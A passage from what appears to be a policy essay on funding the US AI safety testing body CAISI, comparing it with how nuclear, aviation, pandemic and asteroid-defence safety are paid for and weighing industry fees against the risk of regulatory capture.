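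Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget each year, but fees offset most of it, so appropriators don't have to take much from the FBI or NASA to pay for reactor inspections. This removes one of the obstacles that CAISI faces. The Federal Aviation Administration gets most of its money from a trust fund supplied by taxes on tickets, freight and fuel, so passengers pay for much of the safety system and Congress doesn't have to find that money elsewhere.

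AI companies could easily afford the same arrangement. The Institute for Progress's full version of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual research and development spending at its pace in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion programme would equal about 0.35% of American private investment in AI in 2025.

Lawmakers have proposed fees for AI, though not prominently. An early version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a state office for the most capable models and let it charge developers fees. Jones's tax on chips would also make the industry pay, but it would not fund a regulator. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Office's expansion would instead draw on the existing EU budget, and in the United States,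 H.R. 9363 and the administration's request for CAISI rely on appropriations.

The main obstacle to charging AI developers fees is that CAISI's testing is voluntary. Nuclear companies pay because they can't run a reactor without a licence, but an AI company that disliked the bill could decline the test. A fee would need a law that makes testing compulsory or charges developers whether or not they take part, and companies would probably fight it. Fees would do little about the political obstacle to binding rules, but once such rules existed, fees could keep the regulator from depending on annual appropriations.

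Industry money can also make regulators dependent on the companies they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. That was delegation rather than a fee. Companies have less influence when the law fixes their fee and the regulator spends it than when they choose and pay their own assessors. The draft Great American AI Act would use licensed private auditors, which is closer to the riskier arrangement.

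### How much a few cases can settle

A single counterexample shows that an explanation doesn't always hold, but not how much the explanation matters for AI. Doubt about the odds may well keep CAISI's budget down, even though pandemic budgets fall short without such doubt. The three cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Nuclear weapons, which people had already seen used, influenced reactor regulation. Drug companies and hospitals want money for pandemic preparedness. Asteroid defence has no opponents and is handled by a space agency that already existed.

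Governments know roughly what to buy against a virus, an asteroid or a reactor fault, while current safety techniques may not work on much more capable AI systems. This fits the view that uncertainty about remedies, more than uncertainty about risk, holds back spending on AI safety. But medical countermeasures are known remedies, and they still get half of what the agencies say they need.

The choice of cases is also a weakness, because it includes only dangers with budget lines and so leaves out any that governments ignore completely. All the budgets are American, and Britain, which spends much more on AI testing relative to its size, might also spend differently on asteroids or pandemics.

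Timing may matter as much as any of this. Spending on asteroid defence took 22 years to grow from $4 million to $340 million, an average of about 22% a year before adjusting for inflation. CAISI has existed for three years. If its budget grew from $10 million at the same rate, it would reach the Institute for Progress's figure of $84 million in about 2037.
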